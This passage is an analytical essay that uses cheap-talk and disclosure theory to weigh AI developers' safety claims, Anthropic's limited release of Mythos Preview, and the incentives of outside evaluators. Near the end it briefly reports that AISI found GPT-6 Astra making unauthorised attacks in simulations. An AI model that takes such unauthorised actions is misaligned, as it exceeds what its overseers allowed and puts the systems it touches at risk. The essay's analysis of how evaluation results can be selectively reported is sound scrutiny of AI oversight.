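Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it did not have enough computing power to sell it widely. In May, Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this accusation had grown louder as Anthropic's services became known for reliability problems. Anthropic said its only motive was safety.

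The best evidence for the sceptics is the draft announcement that leaked before the launch. In it, Anthropic described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it much more efficient before any general release, according to *Anthropic's server proble*, a short commentary by Victoria. In the same week, Anthropic reduced how much subscribers could use at peak hours. It also bought a great deal of capacity afterwards. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, in the Hindustan Times, lists an April agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and later agreements worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business.

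In its prospectus, Anthropic also warned more generally that without enough computing power it might be unable to train competitive models or "adequately serve its customers", as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. By 30 September it had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The warning is about the company's future, and in it Anthropic does not say that a shortage delayed Mythos Preview.

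A shortage of computing capacity cannot explain how Anthropic restricted access. A company that only lacks capacity can raise prices or start a waiting list. Anthropic instead chose organisations that maintain important software and limited them to security work. When it released Fable 5, it diverted requests about hacking to a weaker model. That filter sorts requests by subject rather than by the computing power they need, and Anthropic kept the filter after it had enough capacity to serve the general public.

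Safety does not fully explain the timing either. The price of a Mythos-class model fell by 60% between April and June, which fits the draft's plan to make the model cheaper to run first. Anthropic probably restricted Mythos Preview both because it could not easily have sold it to everyone in April and because it did not want people to use it for hacking. The shortage matters mainly because it meant Anthropic gave up less by restricting the model.

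### When a claim is worth believing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Such a statement can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want the same thing. But if every developer benefits from calling its model a "leap", developers with weak models will use the word too, and a sensible listener will learn little from it.

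*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that making a statement publicly rather than privately can discourage exaggeration. Investors may reward a claim that alarms regulators, so a developer that exaggerates to please investors risks trouble with regulators. The June order reminded the whole industry of this risk. The deterrent disappears if a developer can privately tell investors that its model is far ahead and officials that it is ordinary.

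Giving something up makes a claim more convincing, provided an honest speaker loses less by it than a dishonest one. Withholding a model can meet this condition. In the original game, releasing a dangerous model alone gives a developer a payoff of −1, so it gains by holding back. A developer that withholds a harmless model and pretends it is dangerous gives up earnings of 2, so it gains only if the publicity is worth more than that.

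Fox makes a version of this argument for Mythos, reasoning that a company that spent more than $1 billion on training would be unlikely to give up the revenue just to create excitement. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, which is a better measure of its sacrifice than the training cost, because it had already spent that money and could sell the model later. If it had capacity for only a quarter of the possible customers, a false alarm would have cost it 0.5 in the game instead of 2, and even modest publicity would have made the false alarm worthwhile. Withholding Mythos Preview was therefore some evidence of sincerity, but less than it would have been from a company with spare computing capacity.

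### Why developers don't disclose everything

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how checkable claims can force companies to disclose information. Suppose developers' safeguards have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can prove its score at no cost. If customers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer above 50 will publish. The average among the silent developers then falls to 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing. Nobody has to require disclosure, because customers take silence as a sign of a low score.

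The argument that developers will publish results because silence looks bad works better for safeguards than for hacking ability. Customers and regulators generally both want safeguards that stop criminals, although customers dislike having harmless requests blocked. With hacking ability, security companies may prefer a high score and regulators a low one. Because they disagree about which result is worst, silence doesn't look equally bad to both, and developers are under less pressure to publish.

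Secret tests further weaken the pressure to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can hide bad results if outsiders don't know whether they have any results at all. In the example above, suppose there is an even chance that a developer has never had its safeguards tested. Customers can then no longer assume the worst about silence, and every developer with a score below about 41 will stay silent. The White House's voluntary testing has this effect because it doesn't require the results or the participants' names to be public. Developers also have legitimate reasons for silence, such as protecting unpatched software, and a company with poor results can give the same reasons.

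A developer that can choose among evaluators can mislead people with accurate results. Suppose that five testers independently measure safeguards whose true score is 50, and their results typically vary by about 10 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 62. A developer that publishes only that score is reporting a real result, and anyone can confirm that the tester obtained it. Readers could correct for the selection only if they knew how many others had tested the model. Requiring developers to register every outside test before it starts would help more than rechecking the published result.

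Model updates create a different problem for Grossman and Milgrom's argument, which assumes that the product stays the same after the test. Results for one checkpoint don't prove what the next can do. AISI's April results for Mythos Preview were genuine but described an older version than the one Glasswing's members were using. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intended to mislead anyone, but a developer that wanted to could submit a weaker checkpoint when it feared regulation and a stronger one when it wanted publicity.

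Some disclosures reveal competitively sensitive data but are still hard to check. In November, OpenAI published how its models had improved on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI considers this data sensitive, and the blogger thezvi called the release "an excellent sign". But the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The release is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to share than of how its models compare with Anthropic's.

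### The evaluator's own incentives

Independent testing is supposed to make developers' claims checkable, but testers have interests too. Suppose an evaluator values access to a developer's next model at 10, and publishing a harsh report would reduce its chance of getting that access by 20 percentage points. The expected loss from publishing is 2. The evaluator will publish the report unchanged only if it values honesty at more than 2, whether for its reputation or its conscience.

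An evaluator can favor a developer, even one that has made no threats, by softening a summary, leaving an awkward question for a later study or choosing a topic the developer will not mind. These choices are harder to detect than a false score because every sentence in the report may still be true.

Anthropic's policy addresses this problem in the outside reviews of its risk reports. It rules out teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies". Reviewing organisations also must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved must not have close personal relationships there. These are good rules, but "entirely" is lenient. A firm that gets 80% of its income from AI developers would pass that test and still depend heavily on them.

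Short contracts make renewal more important. thezvi reports that Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI involves six people for four months, so the question of further work will come up soon after they deliver their findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects that conclusion. This protects Apollo's reputation better than removing the evidence without comment would.

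AISI does not depend on developers for money, but it needs them for early access to closed models. It has still published unwelcome findings, such as GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. Developers also need evaluators with a reputation for honesty, since praise from a tester that never criticises anyone would persuade few customers or governments. A well-known institute can rely on that need more than a small firm with one large client can. A legal right to test would protect both kinds of evaluator, because a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model.
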